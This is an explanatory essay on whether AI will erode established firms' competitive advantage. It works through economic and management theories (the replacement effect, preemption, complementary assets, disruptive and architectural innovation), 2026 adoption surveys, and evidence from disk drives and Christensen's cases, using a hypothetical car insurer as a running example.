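# Whether AI Will Erode the Advantage of Established Firms, and How Middle Managers Resist Its Adoption

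## What does it mean for an established firm to lose its advantage?

Economists call a firm an incumbent if it already has customers, staff and sales in a market when a new technology arrives, and an entrant if it comes into the market with the technology or after it. Entrants have overtaken incumbents in some industries, but in others the incumbents adopted the new technology and grew stronger. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the question of who will win in much of the economy at once. Some of the new competitors are AI-native firms, whose founders built the product or the way of working around AI from the start.

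Part of the dispute concerns what happens inside established firms. One common explanation for slow AI adoption in large firms is that middle managers resist it. Middle managers report to more senior managers, supervise other managers or teams, turn strategy into work and report on the results. Resistance means any action or inaction that delays, weakens or blocks adoption, unless the manager would adopt AI but lacks the data, money or legal permission.

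A hypothetical car insurer sells one million policies a year. Its claims department receives accident reports, examines photographs of the damage and decides what to pay, and the insurer's executives want AI to do most of this work. The insurer is the incumbent. A start-up that sells policies through an app and has settled claims with software since its first day is an AI-native entrant. The insurer's regional head of claims, who reports to the executives and manages a dozen team leaders, is a middle manager. The executives have asked this person to install a system that will shrink the department.

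### Advantage and the assets behind it

Competitive advantage is the ability to earn more than rivals over a long period because of something they cannot easily copy. Scholars of business strategy have never agreed on a more precise definition. Lieberman (2023), in *Is Competitive Advantage Intellectually Sustainable?*, listed five in use, including the highest profit in the industry, an above-average profit and the lowest cost, and argued that researchers should drop the term and name the exact kind of performance they mean. He examines Jay Barney's definition most closely. For Barney, a firm has an advantage when it creates more economic value than firms selling similar products, where economic value is the gap between what customers would be willing to pay and what it costs the firm to supply them. The advantage is sustained if imitators do not compete it away.

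Suppose, for example, that drivers would pay up to $1,100 for a car insurance policy. The insurer pays out $700 in claims per policy and spends $100 on its claims department and $150 on everything else, so its cost is $950 and it creates $150 of value. Its rivals are less well organised and spend $150 on their claims departments, so their cost is $1,000 and they create $100 of value. The insurer's advantage is the difference, $50. If competition holds the price at $1,000, where the rivals only just cover their costs, the insurer earns $50 a policy, or $50 million a year on a million policies.

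Different definitions of advantage can point to different firms when the firms vary in size. Lieberman imagines five firms that can each make one unit, at costs of $2, $4, $6, $8 and $10, in a market where the price is $10. The lowest-cost firm earns $8 and has the advantage on every definition. He then shrinks that firm and enlarges the one with a cost of $4. The small firm still has the best margin, but the larger one now makes the most money, and most people offered one of the firms as a gift would choose the larger. Much of the disagreement about AI start-ups is of this kind. An AI-native insurer with 20,000 customers may have a real cost advantage for years without noticeably reducing the incumbent's total profit.

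Low cost is also seldom enough for a firm to profit from a technology. In a 1986 paper, later revised as *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece argues that the firm needs complementary assets as well, such as distribution, brand, data, licences and customer relationships. His best-known example is EMI, the British company that developed the CAT scanner. It brought the machine to the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight, while later arrivals made money from it. Where rivals can easily copy a technology, Teece argues, profit depends on who controls these assets and on what terms others can use them.

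He separates generic assets, which anyone can buy and which need no tailoring, from specialised ones, where the innovation depends on the asset, the asset depends on the innovation, or both. For the insurer, rented computing is generic. Its agreements with repair garages and its records of past accidents are closer to the specialised kind, and the start-up cannot buy ready-made equivalents.

Whether a firm seems to have gained or lost an advantage depends heavily on when one looks. Teece's example of a follower that won is IBM, whose 1981 personal computer was not technically advanced but sold more than 500,000 units by the end of 1984. He thought that IBM might have "irreversibly eclipsed" Apple, but IBM sold its personal computer business to Lenovo in 2005.

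### Where the gains can go

People who predict that AI will erode the advantage of established firms may mean any of four things. In car insurance, for example, customers may move to new firms, such as a start-up with an app. They may move to other established insurers that used AI sooner or better, so that old firms keep the market and only their ranking changes. All the insurers may adopt AI at about the same time, and competition may then pass the savings on to drivers as lower prices. Or the companies that sell AI may charge insurers enough to keep the gains themselves.

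Each of these outcomes calls for a different response from an executive, a regulator or an investor, but they can look identical in the insurer's accounts. Suppose AI cuts the cost of the claims department from $100 to $50 a policy.

| What happens | Price | Claims department | Fee to AI supplier | Profit per policy | Policies | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000 | $100 | $0 | $50 | 1 million | $50 million |
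| Only this insurer adopts | $1,000 | $50 | $0 | $100 | 1 million | $100 million |
| It adopts, but half its customers leave for a better service | $1,000 | $50 | $0 | $100 | 500,000 | $50 million |
| Every insurer saves $50 a policy | $950 | $50 | $0 | $50 | 1 million | $50 million |
| The AI supplier charges $50 a policy | $1,000 | $50 | $50 | $50 | 1 million | $50 million |
| AI brings every claims department down to $50 | $900 | $50 | $0 | $0 | 1 million | $0 |

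In three of the rows, the insurer has halved the cost of handling claims and earns exactly what it earned before. The row in which half the customers leave overstates the insurer's earnings, because it assumes that all other costs fall in proportion to sales, and the costs of offices and computer systems do not.

The two rows in which every insurer adopts AI differ in what happens to the insurer's lead. If AI cuts everyone's cost per policy by $50, the price falls by $50, drivers save $50 million a year on the insurer's policies alone, and the insurer keeps its lead because it is still $50 cheaper than its rivals. If instead AI brings good and bad claims departments to the same level, the lead disappears, because it came from having a better department. Only this second case is erosion in Barney's sense, so it matters whether AI helps every firm equally or helps the weaker firms most.

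Barney himself says in the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage* that "AI will not be a source of competitive advantage." *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, which he wrote for MIT Sloan Management Review with the computer scientist David Wingate and Barclay Burns of Utah Valley University, argues that once every company uses AI, it will lift whole markets without favouring any one company, and the creativity of their people will set companies apart. The argument is sound given its premise that every company has adopted AI, but it leaves open who earns what in the years before that, and whether firms with equal access to AI will use it equally well.

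Some early evidence suggests that AI suppliers are doing better than their customers. *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Google's cloud business grew 63% and Amazon's 28% in the first quarter of 2026, while productivity gains remained elusive among the companies that buy such services. However, these growth figures measure sales, not profit. The five largest builders of data centres were on course to spend over $650 billion in 2026, and until that spending pays off, it is too early to say that they have captured the gains.

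Some of the gain may never leave the firm. Lieberman compares two companies that each have one computer and produce five units. One needs three managers and the other four, and a manager's salary equals the price of one unit, so the leaner company makes twice the profit. If its managers develop skills that are useful only in that company and bargain for half the profit, the owners of both companies earn the same, even though the leaner company is more productive. The insurer's owners could also miss out on a gain without any bargaining. If the head of claims installs the system but keeps all the staff on the old work, the insurer does not get the $50 saving.

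### What the usual measures show

Market share is the easiest figure to find, and it falls when a firm loses customers to either entrants or established rivals. But it stays flat when, for example, all insurers cut their prices together, and it leaves out customers who stop buying from anyone. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. A software vendor that loses a sale this way may keep the same share of the remaining sales.

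Economists usually measure concentration, the degree to which a few firms dominate a market, by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Five insurers with 20% each give a total of 2,000. If the start-up drives one of them out and takes all its business, the total is still 2,000. Concentration therefore shows how many strong firms there are, but not whether they are the same firms as ten years ago.

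The markup, the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit, is a common sign of market power. The insurer's markup before AI is $1,000 divided by $950, about 1.05. If the AI supplier charges a flat $50 million a year instead of $50 a policy, one more policy costs only $900 and the markup rises to 1.11, but the yearly profit is still $50 million. Software tends to replace costs that grow with output with fixed costs, so a rising markup in an industry that uses a lot of AI may reflect only that change, not greater market power.

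Counts of firms opening and closing give a one-person insurance broker the same weight as a well-funded challenger. They can also mislead about success, because a start-up bought by an incumbent may disappear from the figures even though its founders have done very well.

Profits can be slow to show a shift in advantage. Lieberman points out that an entrant that grows fast can take a decade or more to earn steady profits, partly because growth itself depresses them. Share prices avoid this delay because they reflect the profits investors expect. They move within minutes of a product launch, so they help date a change in investors' opinion. But most young AI firms have no listed shares, and when an insurer's shares fall on news about AI, an observer cannot tell from the fall alone whether investors fear the start-up, a price war or the bill from the insurer's AI supplier.

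### How far firms had adopted AI by late 2026

In December 2026, 25.0% of American business establishments were using AI, according to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which Goldman Sachs economists follow in a regular report. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, adds that 28.2% expected to be using AI within six months and that adoption among computing and publishing firms was already above 60%. Overall adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

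The bureau's series has breaks because the survey question changed twice. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses in September 2023 said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began to ask about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. It stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). On 19 October, because of an executive order, the bureau began to ask businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to mean AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The December figure probably rests at least partly on this new question, and the effect of the change is unclear.

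Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison's averages of six successive surveys, up to early October, put use at 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees and at 21% to 24% in every size class below 50. Because most firms are tiny, counting every firm equally understates how much of the economy AI has reached. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

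Other surveys find far higher rates of AI use than the Census Bureau's. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69% of firms were using AI, with higher rates among younger and more productive firms. The two surveys differ in countries, questions and choice of firms, so neither figure refutes the other. The executives reported using AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

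Surveys of employees also show that many use AI but few use it daily. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% a few times a week and 16% daily. Daily use in finance was 29%, behind only technology. Frequent users told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing, though most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort, according to Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

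McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026 bears most directly on profit. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, and 80% said it had made them personally more productive. But only 37% attributed any effect on operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year before, and about 6% said the effect was at least 5% of profit and called the value significant. These are respondents' own estimates, and McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

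A flat 37% does not show that AI fails to save money. Respondents most often reported lower costs in supply chains, manufacturing and service operations, which include an insurer's claims department. The table sets out ways that a department's costs can fall without raising the firm's profit. Profit may also stay the same because the savings are small beside the whole business, or because the costs of reorganising come before the benefits, a pattern economists call the J-curve. The low adoption figures favour these last two explanations for now, since competitors who have not yet adopted AI can hardly have competed its gains away.

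## Why would a strong firm fall behind when technology changes?

Established firms usually have more money, data and customers than newcomers, so their defeats need explaining. Economists have looked mainly at incentives. A firm that already earns good profits may gain less from a new technology than a newcomer would. Management scholars have focused more on firms that wanted the technology, spent heavily on it and still lost. Each explanation depends on conditions that may or may not hold for AI.

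### What adoption is worth, with and without a rival

Suppose an insurer has no competitors and makes a profit of $100 million a year. New claims software would raise that to $140 million. If a start-up adopted the software and the insurer did not, the start-up would make $60 million and the insurer $50 million.

| Who has the software | Insurer's yearly profit | Start-up's yearly profit | Together |
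|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Only the insurer | $140 million | $0 | $140 million |
| Only the start-up | $50 million | $60 million | $110 million |

As long as no start-up can enter, the software is worth only $40 million a year to the insurer, because the other $100 million replaces profit it already had. The start-up has no profit to replace, so it would gain the full $60 million. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, made this argument about inventions that cut costs, and economists now call it the replacement effect. The effect matters when the software, including retraining and reorganising, costs between $40 million and $60 million a year, because then only the start-up would pay for it. At a lower cost, the insurer would also gain from adopting it.

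Arrow assumed that no competitor could enter the monopolist's market. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what happens when a newcomer can enter by winning the patent on the new technology, and the firm that spends the most is certain to win it. The insurer would then earn $140 million if it won the patent and $50 million if it lost, so it will bid up to $90 million. The start-up will bid no more than $60 million, so the insurer wins and keeps its monopoly, a strategy known as preemption. Of the insurer's $90 million, $40 million is the gain from the software and $50 million is the value of keeping the start-up out.

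The insurer outbids the start-up because it would earn $140 million alone, more than the $60 million and $50 million the two firms would earn as rivals. One firm alone usually earns more than two rivals combined, since competition lowers prices, which shifts part of the profit to customers. The start-up would win if the two firms together earned more than the insurer would alone. For example, a start-up that also served drivers the insurer had always turned away might earn $100 million, and it would then outbid the insurer. The start-up would also win if the insurer used the software badly. If the insurer's profit with the software were only $105 million, it would bid at most $55 million, less than the start-up's $60 million.

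Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, lists other assumptions the result depends on: the highest bidder is almost sure to win, the patent shuts out everyone else, and the newcomer has no other way into the market. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, drops the first assumption. In her model, spending raises a firm's chance of success without guaranteeing it, and the incumbent spends less than the challenger.

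The software's value to the insurer depends on how likely the start-up is to succeed if the insurer holds back. As a rough calculation, suppose the insurer puts that chance at 20%. Holding back is then worth $90 million on average, so the software is worth $50 million to the insurer, still less than to the start-up. Above a 40% chance, the software is worth more to the insurer than to the start-up. But if the software is so good that the start-up could ignore the insurer's old methods and earn the whole $140 million, it is worth less to the insurer unless the start-up is certain to succeed. Gilbert finds the opposite when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one. In that case, the incumbent may spend more than twice as much as the challenger.

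The start-up may also prefer to sell the software, which is worth $60 million a year to it and $90 million to the insurer, so any price in between suits both. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if firms can sell their patents, newcomers who are better at developing the technology always win the patent race. The insurer can then buy the result and keep its market. It might even buy the software and never use it, which Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) call shelving, since keeping the start-up out is worth $50 million on its own.

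The preemption argument does not fit AI well, because nobody has exclusive rights to it. Any insurer or start-up can rent a capable model, so adopting early does not keep rivals out. Suppose the start-up will enter whatever the insurer does, and the insurer would then earn $50 million a year without the software or $65 million if both firms have it. Adopting is worth $15 million a year to the insurer, less than when it had no rival. An insurer can still preempt rivals with things it alone controls, such as exclusive agreements with repair garages.

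The replacement effect is strongest for firms that sell the work AI makes cheaper. A law firm that bills by the hour loses income when software shortens the job, whereas a car insurer doesn't lose policies by halving its claims costs. A firm whose existing sales are at risk may still do well if it can sell the old and new products side by side. An insurer, for example, could offer a cheap policy with automated claims and a more expensive one with a human adjuster. Gilbert describes models in which a monopolist earns more from selling both products than a newcomer earns from the new one alone. The monopolist loses this advantage once the new product makes the old one obsolete.

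How much a firm values a new process also depends on how intensely firms compete. Gilbert reports a model by the economist Boone in which firms start with different costs. The most efficient firm values a new process most when competition is intense, and the least efficient firm values it most when competition is weak. If this result carries over to technology that anyone can rent, AI should widen the leader's advantage in highly competitive markets and help laggards catch up where competition is weak.

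### Skills and complementary assets

Incentives cannot explain why a firm adopts a technology eagerly and still loses. In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson looked instead at how a breakthrough affects the skills a firm already has. They called a change competence-destroying if developing and making the product required new skills and knowledge, and competence-enhancing if it built on existing know-how. They expected established firms to become more dominant after a competence-enhancing change, and many newcomers to enter after a competence-destroying one. Evidence from airlines, cement and minicomputers supported them, although the airlines had not had a competence-destroying change, according to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, a summary of their paper.

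A firm whose technical skills have lost their value may still own the complementary assets that newcomers need to sell their products. Rothaermel and Hill's *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (2005) combined Teece's argument about such assets with Tushman and Anderson's argument and followed four industries over 26 years. In all four, a new technology devalued established firms' technical skills, but not always their other assets.

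Makers of personal computers used off-the-shelf parts and sold largely through shops, so older computer companies got little use from the sales forces they had built to serve corporate computing departments. In steel, newcomers melted scrap in electric furnaces at small mills and sold through existing resellers. Their share of American steel sales grew from nothing to half in the 30 years to 2000.

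In biotechnology, by contrast, the start-up Genentech developed the first genetically engineered insulin but relied on the established drug company Eli Lilly to take it through clinical trials and sell it. Mobile phone companies similarly needed the old telephone companies' switching networks. After the new technology arrived in each industry, established drug companies formed an average of 78 alliances a year and telephone companies formed 53, compared with five in computers and six in steel.

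Rothaermel and Hill predicted that established firms as a group would do worse where newcomers could buy the complementary assets on the open market and better where they could not, and their results broadly agreed. They also expected cash to help most where the assets were for sale, because a firm with nothing to offer a start-up has to buy it outright, and research ability to help most where start-ups want partners, because start-ups prefer a partner that understands the technology. However, the evidence covers only four industries, and the researchers classified them when the outcomes were already well known. A looser reading of "specialised" could move an industry from one group to the other.

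By this reasoning, AI should resemble biotechnology for a car insurer. Software replaces much of its adjusters' knowledge of routine damage, but a start-up still needs a licence, capital, garages and records of past accidents. Start-ups should therefore seek partnerships with insurers, and insurers should get a good share of the profit. A software vendor whose customers can now build the same feature themselves is closer to the old computer makers, since those who do so need neither its programmers nor its sales force.

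It is unclear whether AI will turn specialised assets into generic ones. If drivers come to rely on AI assistants to compare policies, an insurer's brand and network of agents will matter less, but its licence will matter as much as before.

### Disruptive innovation

The best-known explanation of why leading firms fail is that they follow their existing customers. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) studied makers of computer disk drives and found that established firms led every change that gave those customers more of what they wanted, even when it cost over $100 million. The firms lost to products that those customers did not want. He rejected the idea that technology had moved too fast or become too difficult for the leaders.

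He argues that established firms improve their products faster than customers' needs grow, so in time they offer more than many customers will pay for. A newcomer then introduces a product that is worse on the usual measures but cheaper, smaller or more convenient, and sells it to customers at the bottom of the market or to people who had bought nothing before. The established firms don't compete for these customers because the margins are low and their best customers have no use for the product. Meanwhile, the newcomer improves the product until mainstream customers want it too.

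In 1981, the new 5.25-inch disk drive was worse than the standard 8-inch drive for minicomputer makers. It held 10 megabytes instead of 60 and cost four times as much per megabyte, so they had no reason to buy it. But it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, which suited the makers of the first desktop computers.

AI meets some of these conditions in some markets. Automated legal or tax advice that is worse than a good professional's may still appeal to people who could never afford the professional. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) calls this a new-market disruption and warns that incumbents may not notice it, because it takes none of their customers at first. The paper also treats disruption as relative, so the same innovation can threaten one firm and strengthen another. Faster claims handling pleases an insurer's best customers,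 and on Christensen's account established firms usually win when an innovation serves those customers.

AI most clearly fails the condition in Christensen's theory that established firms neglect the new technology. His incumbents had no motive to invest, whereas most organisations in McKinsey's 2026 survey already use AI regularly, and large American firms use it far more than small ones. This counts against applying the theory to the whole economy, though later research reviewed by Christensen and colleagues weakens the objection. Clark Gilbert's study of newspapers facing digital media found that executives who saw the change as a threat put more money into it, but other kinds of inertia could still block adoption. One newspaper kept its lead through the transition after setting up a separate venture from the start. The attention and money executives give to AI therefore rule out indifference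 as the obstacle, but a firm can spend the money without changing how it works.

### Architectural innovation

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, explain how a firm can invest heavily in a new technology and still misunderstand it. They distinguish knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts fit together. A company that makes large ceiling fans knows about blades, motors and controls. A competitor's small portable fan would have much the same parts, but motor size, blade size, airflow and weight would affect one another in new ways. Henderson and Clark call this an architectural innovation because it changes how the parts fit together but not the basic ideas behind each part.

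A firm has trouble updating its knowledge of the links between a product's parts because it stops treating them as something it knows. Once an industry has settled on a standard design, the firm organizes itself around that design. The motor group and the blade group meet weekly because motors and blades affect each other. Engineers learn which information they can ignore, and they try the solutions that worked last time. These habits save much effort while the design stays the same. When the links change, the groups keep meeting but may discuss the wrong things, and they have learned to ignore the kind of information that would warn them.

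Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. These machines press a patterned mask against a silicon wafer and shine light through the mask to print circuits. Contact damages the mask, so Kasper added a setting that held it slightly above the wafer. The company treated this as a routine extension and made only small changes to the mechanism that set the gap. That mechanism had hardly affected print quality on the old machines. Now it had to hold the mask at a precise height and parallel to the wafer, and its accuracy depended on how it worked with the rest of the machine.

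When customers complained, Kasper blamed mistakes the customers had made in processing the wafers, which had been the usual cause of trouble before. When Canon released a machine with a redesigned gap mechanism, a Kasper team judged it by the standards for contact aligners and called it "merely a copy" of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981. Canon took 67% of sales of this type of machine up to 1986, compared with Kasper's 8%. Henderson and Clark acknowledge other causes of Kasper's decline, including rapid changes of top management and trouble with high-volume manufacturing.

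Henderson and Clark interviewed over a hundred people and found that a new firm took the lead in each of the four generations of equipment that followed the contact aligner, although the old leader had nearly always invested heavily in the next generation. In disk drives, however, Christensen found that established firms led even architectural changes when existing customers wanted the result. A firm can evidently learn a new architecture when its customers ask for it, so Kasper's failure in aligners may be partly due to the small size of the firms and the speed of change in that industry.

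Henderson and Clark suggested that the idea could extend to any work that a firm divides into linked tasks, such as manufacturing, marketing or finance. Claims handling is work of this kind. At the insurer, a call handler records the accident, an adjuster estimates the damage, a team leader approves the estimate, a fraud team checks a sample and another team pays. If the insurer gives the estimating to AI and changes nothing else, the estimate takes seconds, but the claim still waits for the team leader.

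An AI-native insurer might use the same model to estimate the damage as soon as the photographs arrive, pay the same day and send only disputed or suspicious claims to people. To match it, the established insurer would have to move the fraud check ahead of payment, send estimates straight to garages and find other work for its team leaders. These changes might look harmful in its own reports. Once software settles the easy claims, the average time an adjuster spends on a claim will rise, and if executives judge the department by that average, it will appear to be getting worse. Middle managers also influence how executives see the department, since they choose much of what executives hear.

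Adoption is therefore weak evidence that an established firm is safe. Nearly half the aligners that Kasper sold from 1974 had the new setting, but customers rarely used it. Many firms may be in a similar position with AI, since the executives in the four-country survey spent little time using it. Some may have found, though, that it does not yet help with their work.

Executives can hardly miss AI as Kasper missed Canon's improvement, so in this respect they are closer to GCA, a later leader in the same industry. GCA eventually recognised the full threat from Nikon's new machine but still could not match it, because it had organised its engineers by component and few were responsible for how the components worked together. At the insurer, the heads of claims, fraud and payments each control one stage, and perhaps nobody below the chief executive controls the order of the stages. Newcomers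 also have to learn the new arrangement, and they may settle on a bad one because they lack long experience of fraud and disputes, but they have no old arrangement to dismantle first.

Established firms will spend little on AI if weak incentives are the obstacle. If architecture is the obstacle, they will spend heavily but gain little until they rearrange the work, while newcomers using the same models do better. AI is already in wide use, yet only a minority of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey attributed any effect on operating profit to it. This fits the architectural explanation better, but the survey results would look the same if firms were halfway through a successful reorganisation.

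## How often have newcomers beaten established firms in the past?

The theories of why strong firms fall behind came from studying a few industries, and researchers have studied disk drives more closely than any other. The DISK/TREND Report, an annual trade publication, listed the world's 178 makers of hard disk drives from 1977 to 1999, so researchers can trace each firm from its first product to its exit. Over that period the standard disk shrank from 14 inches to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5, and a new group of firms entered with each size.

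### Disk drives

Large companies that made many of their own parts led the disk drive industry at first, and most later left it, as the theory of disruptive innovation describes. To check whether the newcomers simply had better designers, Christensen (1993), in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, compared how much performance each group of firms got out of a given set of components and found no statistically significant difference. Established disk drive makers were therefore not stuck with an outdated way of designing, unlike Kasper in chip-printing machines.

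The histories of individual firms are harder to classify. Quantum, a start-up founded in 1979, did very well with 8-inch drives but almost completely missed the 5.25-inch generation. In 1986–87, as its revenue disappeared, it absorbed a partly owned subsidiary that made 3.5-inch drives. The subsidiary's executives took charge and regarded the result as a new company, although it kept the old name. Whether Quantum counts as a survivor or as a failure followed by a new success depends on whether a researcher tracks the name or the business.

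Seagate grew by selling 5.25-inch drives, but by 1988 it was losing sales to makers of 3.5-inch drives. In 1989 it bought the disk drive business of Control Data, the largest of the old integrated makers that sold drives to other companies. Christensen agrees with most industry observers that the purchase saved Seagate. It also moved Control Data's sales from the integrated firms to the start-ups in his figures, so newcomers gained part of their market share that year by buying an incumbent. In 1993 Seagate was a weak third in drives for personal computers, behind the two firms that had pioneered the 3.5-inch size. But it was one of the three makers left in 2016, down from a dozen in 1996, according to a later study by Igami and Kosuke Uetake.

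In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), the economist Mitsuru Igami used the trade reports to study why established makers moved late. He focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes went into the same desktop computers and competed directly. He set out to separate the effects of cannibalisation, preemption and any difference between established firms and newcomers in the cost of introducing the new drive.

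In his 2013 draft, Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes of drive, which shows how many sales a new drive would take from the old one. He then worked out production costs and used them to calculate each firm's yearly profit for any number of competitors making either size. Finally, he searched for the adoption and entry costs that best explained firms' yearly choices to leave the industry, carry on with the old drive or introduce the new one.

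The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that introducing the new drive cost between $0.6 billion and $1.6 billion, and that established firms paid less than newcomers, presumably because they could reuse some of what they already had.

Igami then recalculated the industry's history with one cause removed at a time. To remove cannibalisation, he split each established firm, on paper, into a company that kept the old drive and an independent company that decided whether to make the new one, with no reason to care about lost sales of the old one. The gap between newcomers and established firms then shrank by 57%. To remove preemption, he made established firms act as if newcomers would not react to them, and 38% fewer of them eventually adopted the new drive. Both incentives were strong, but the fear of losing existing sales outweighed the wish to keep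 rivals out.

These estimates come from a simplified model in which Igami assumed that firms of the same type differed only by chance and that all firms foresaw the growth in demand equally well, contrary to Christensen's account. If established firms did misjudge the new drive, or if slow committees held them back, these handicaps would appear in the model as a higher cost of adoption. Established firms' estimated cost was still lower than newcomers', so the advantages of experience outweighed any such handicaps. However, the newcomers' cost includes setting up a business from nothing, and Igami notes that newcomers may still have been better at the innovation itself.

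Igami's draft also suggests that established firms had little time to act. He estimates that an established firm's yearly chance of adopting the new drive rose to 37% by 1988 and then dropped to 1%. By then about a dozen firms made 3.5-inch drives, and a thirteenth could not expect to recover its costs. A firm that had not yet switched did better to keep selling the old drive until demand ran out, even though this would look like inertia from outside.

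The draft pooled all four changes of size and found that only about half of the major established makers moved to the next size, on average about two years after the newcomers. But late movers often did well. At the peak, seven established firms and ten newcomers made 3.5-inch drives. In 1998, four of the established firms and three of the newcomers were left, and all the firms that had made only the old size were gone.

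### Christensen's 77 cases

Christensen described 77 cases of disruption, from department stores to email, in his first two books, the second of which he wrote with Michael Raynor. He had argued that only detailed case histories could test his theory, because statistics were too blunt. So for *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, King and Baatartogtokh (2015) questioned 79 experts, at least one for every case. Over half were academics, and others had written histories of the industries or worked in them. The researchers didn't mention disruptive innovation until the end of each conversation, to avoid influencing the answers.

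They asked about four elements of the theory.

| Element of the theory | Cases that fit | Cases that do not | Example of a case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 | 24 | Local butchers, whose tools had not changed for decades |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 | 60 | Surgery, before endoscopy |
| Established firms were able to respond | 47 | 30 | Postal services facing email |
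| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 | 29 | Lenders, whom credit scoring helped |

Only seven of the 77 cases fit all four elements, among them Salesforce, QuickBooks and Amazon. In the theory, the elements are steps in one process, so they should tend to occur together. If they were unrelated, four or five cases would fit all four by chance, only slightly fewer than the seven observed.

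The second element was the main problem. The experts doubted that customers had been getting more than they wanted. One medical expert asked what too much improvement in surgery would mean, "too little risk of death?" The experts had doubts even about computing, where King and Baatartogtokh had expected to find this pattern. Data networks became much faster, for example, but customers kept finding uses for the extra speed.

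The third element affects how much blame managers deserve. American law schools could not respond freely to online teaching because the American Bar Association limited how many hours of it they could offer. Regulators kept U.S. airlines from competing on price until 1978. Christensen thought that wood-products companies should have anticipated plastics, but an engineering professor said it was unreasonable to expect companies skilled in forestry and sawmilling to become plastics makers.

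Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected to how King and Baatartogtokh used the counts. In *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, a post on the blog Digitopoly, he argued that the theory concerns well-run firms that are improving their products, so the 24 cases that lack the first element do not test it. He would also ignore the second element, which he considers a side issue, and count how many of the remaining 53 cases ended in failure, which he would define as a blow from which a firm never recovers.

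Based on the published counts, anywhere from 24 to 48 of those 53 firms (45% to 91%) could have lost ground under the looser definition of floundering. Gans's stricter definition would lower that number.

Baatartogtokh replied under the post that the second element cannot be dropped, because it explains why established firms leave part of the market open. He added that Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases themselves, so the sample was as favourable to the theory as any could be.

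The journal then published a debate, *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (2016), by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School counted more than 40 earlier articles that tested or challenged the theory, and complained that the survey had barely one expert per industry. Martin Bienenstock, a lawyer, called the figure of seven cases meaningless. He argued that Christensen had never tried to explain every decline, but had offered a way to tell which initially inferior products would take a leader's market.

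Bienenstock's defence makes the theory a tool for prediction, but its record of prediction is poor. Christensen and Joseph Bower warned that disk drive makers were ignoring 1.8-inch drives just as their predecessors had ignored earlier sizes. When an executive at Conner Peripherals publicly disagreed, they replied that he was making the mistake they had described. Manufacturers later dropped the 1.8-inch drive. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging, but better scanners have left ultrasound with specialised uses such as prenatal care. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (King, 2017) points out that Christensen also used the theory to play down the iPhone's prospects. These are a few known errors, not a full count of his predictions, but he made these predictions before anyone could fit the theory to the result.

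King had already tested the theory in two papers with Christopher Tucci, but the papers drew little attention outside universities, according to Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory*. Christensen's supporters can still argue that he was right about the danger, since managers in several of the 77 cases did overlook a threat. King and Baatartogtokh recommend keeping the theory as a warning.

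The established firms in these cases also seem to have lost for other reasons. Some had old obligations that no newcomer had. American steelmakers had agreed to expensive pensions and health care while trade barriers protected them, and could not afford them once the barriers fell. The small mills that took half of American steel sales had a cheaper process, but also far fewer pensioners. In at least 40% of the cases, a change in the economics of size left room for only a few firms. Railways let a handful of large meatpackers undercut local butchers, and online selling made the bookseller Borders' superstores a burden.

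The third suggestion is that newcomers often win simply because there are more of them. King and Baatartogtokh think this happened in at least 30% of the cases. After the Second World War, hundreds of restaurant chains opened along America's new highways. Old chains such as Howard Johnson's tried new ideas as readily as the newcomers, but McDonald's and Burger King turned out to have better ones.

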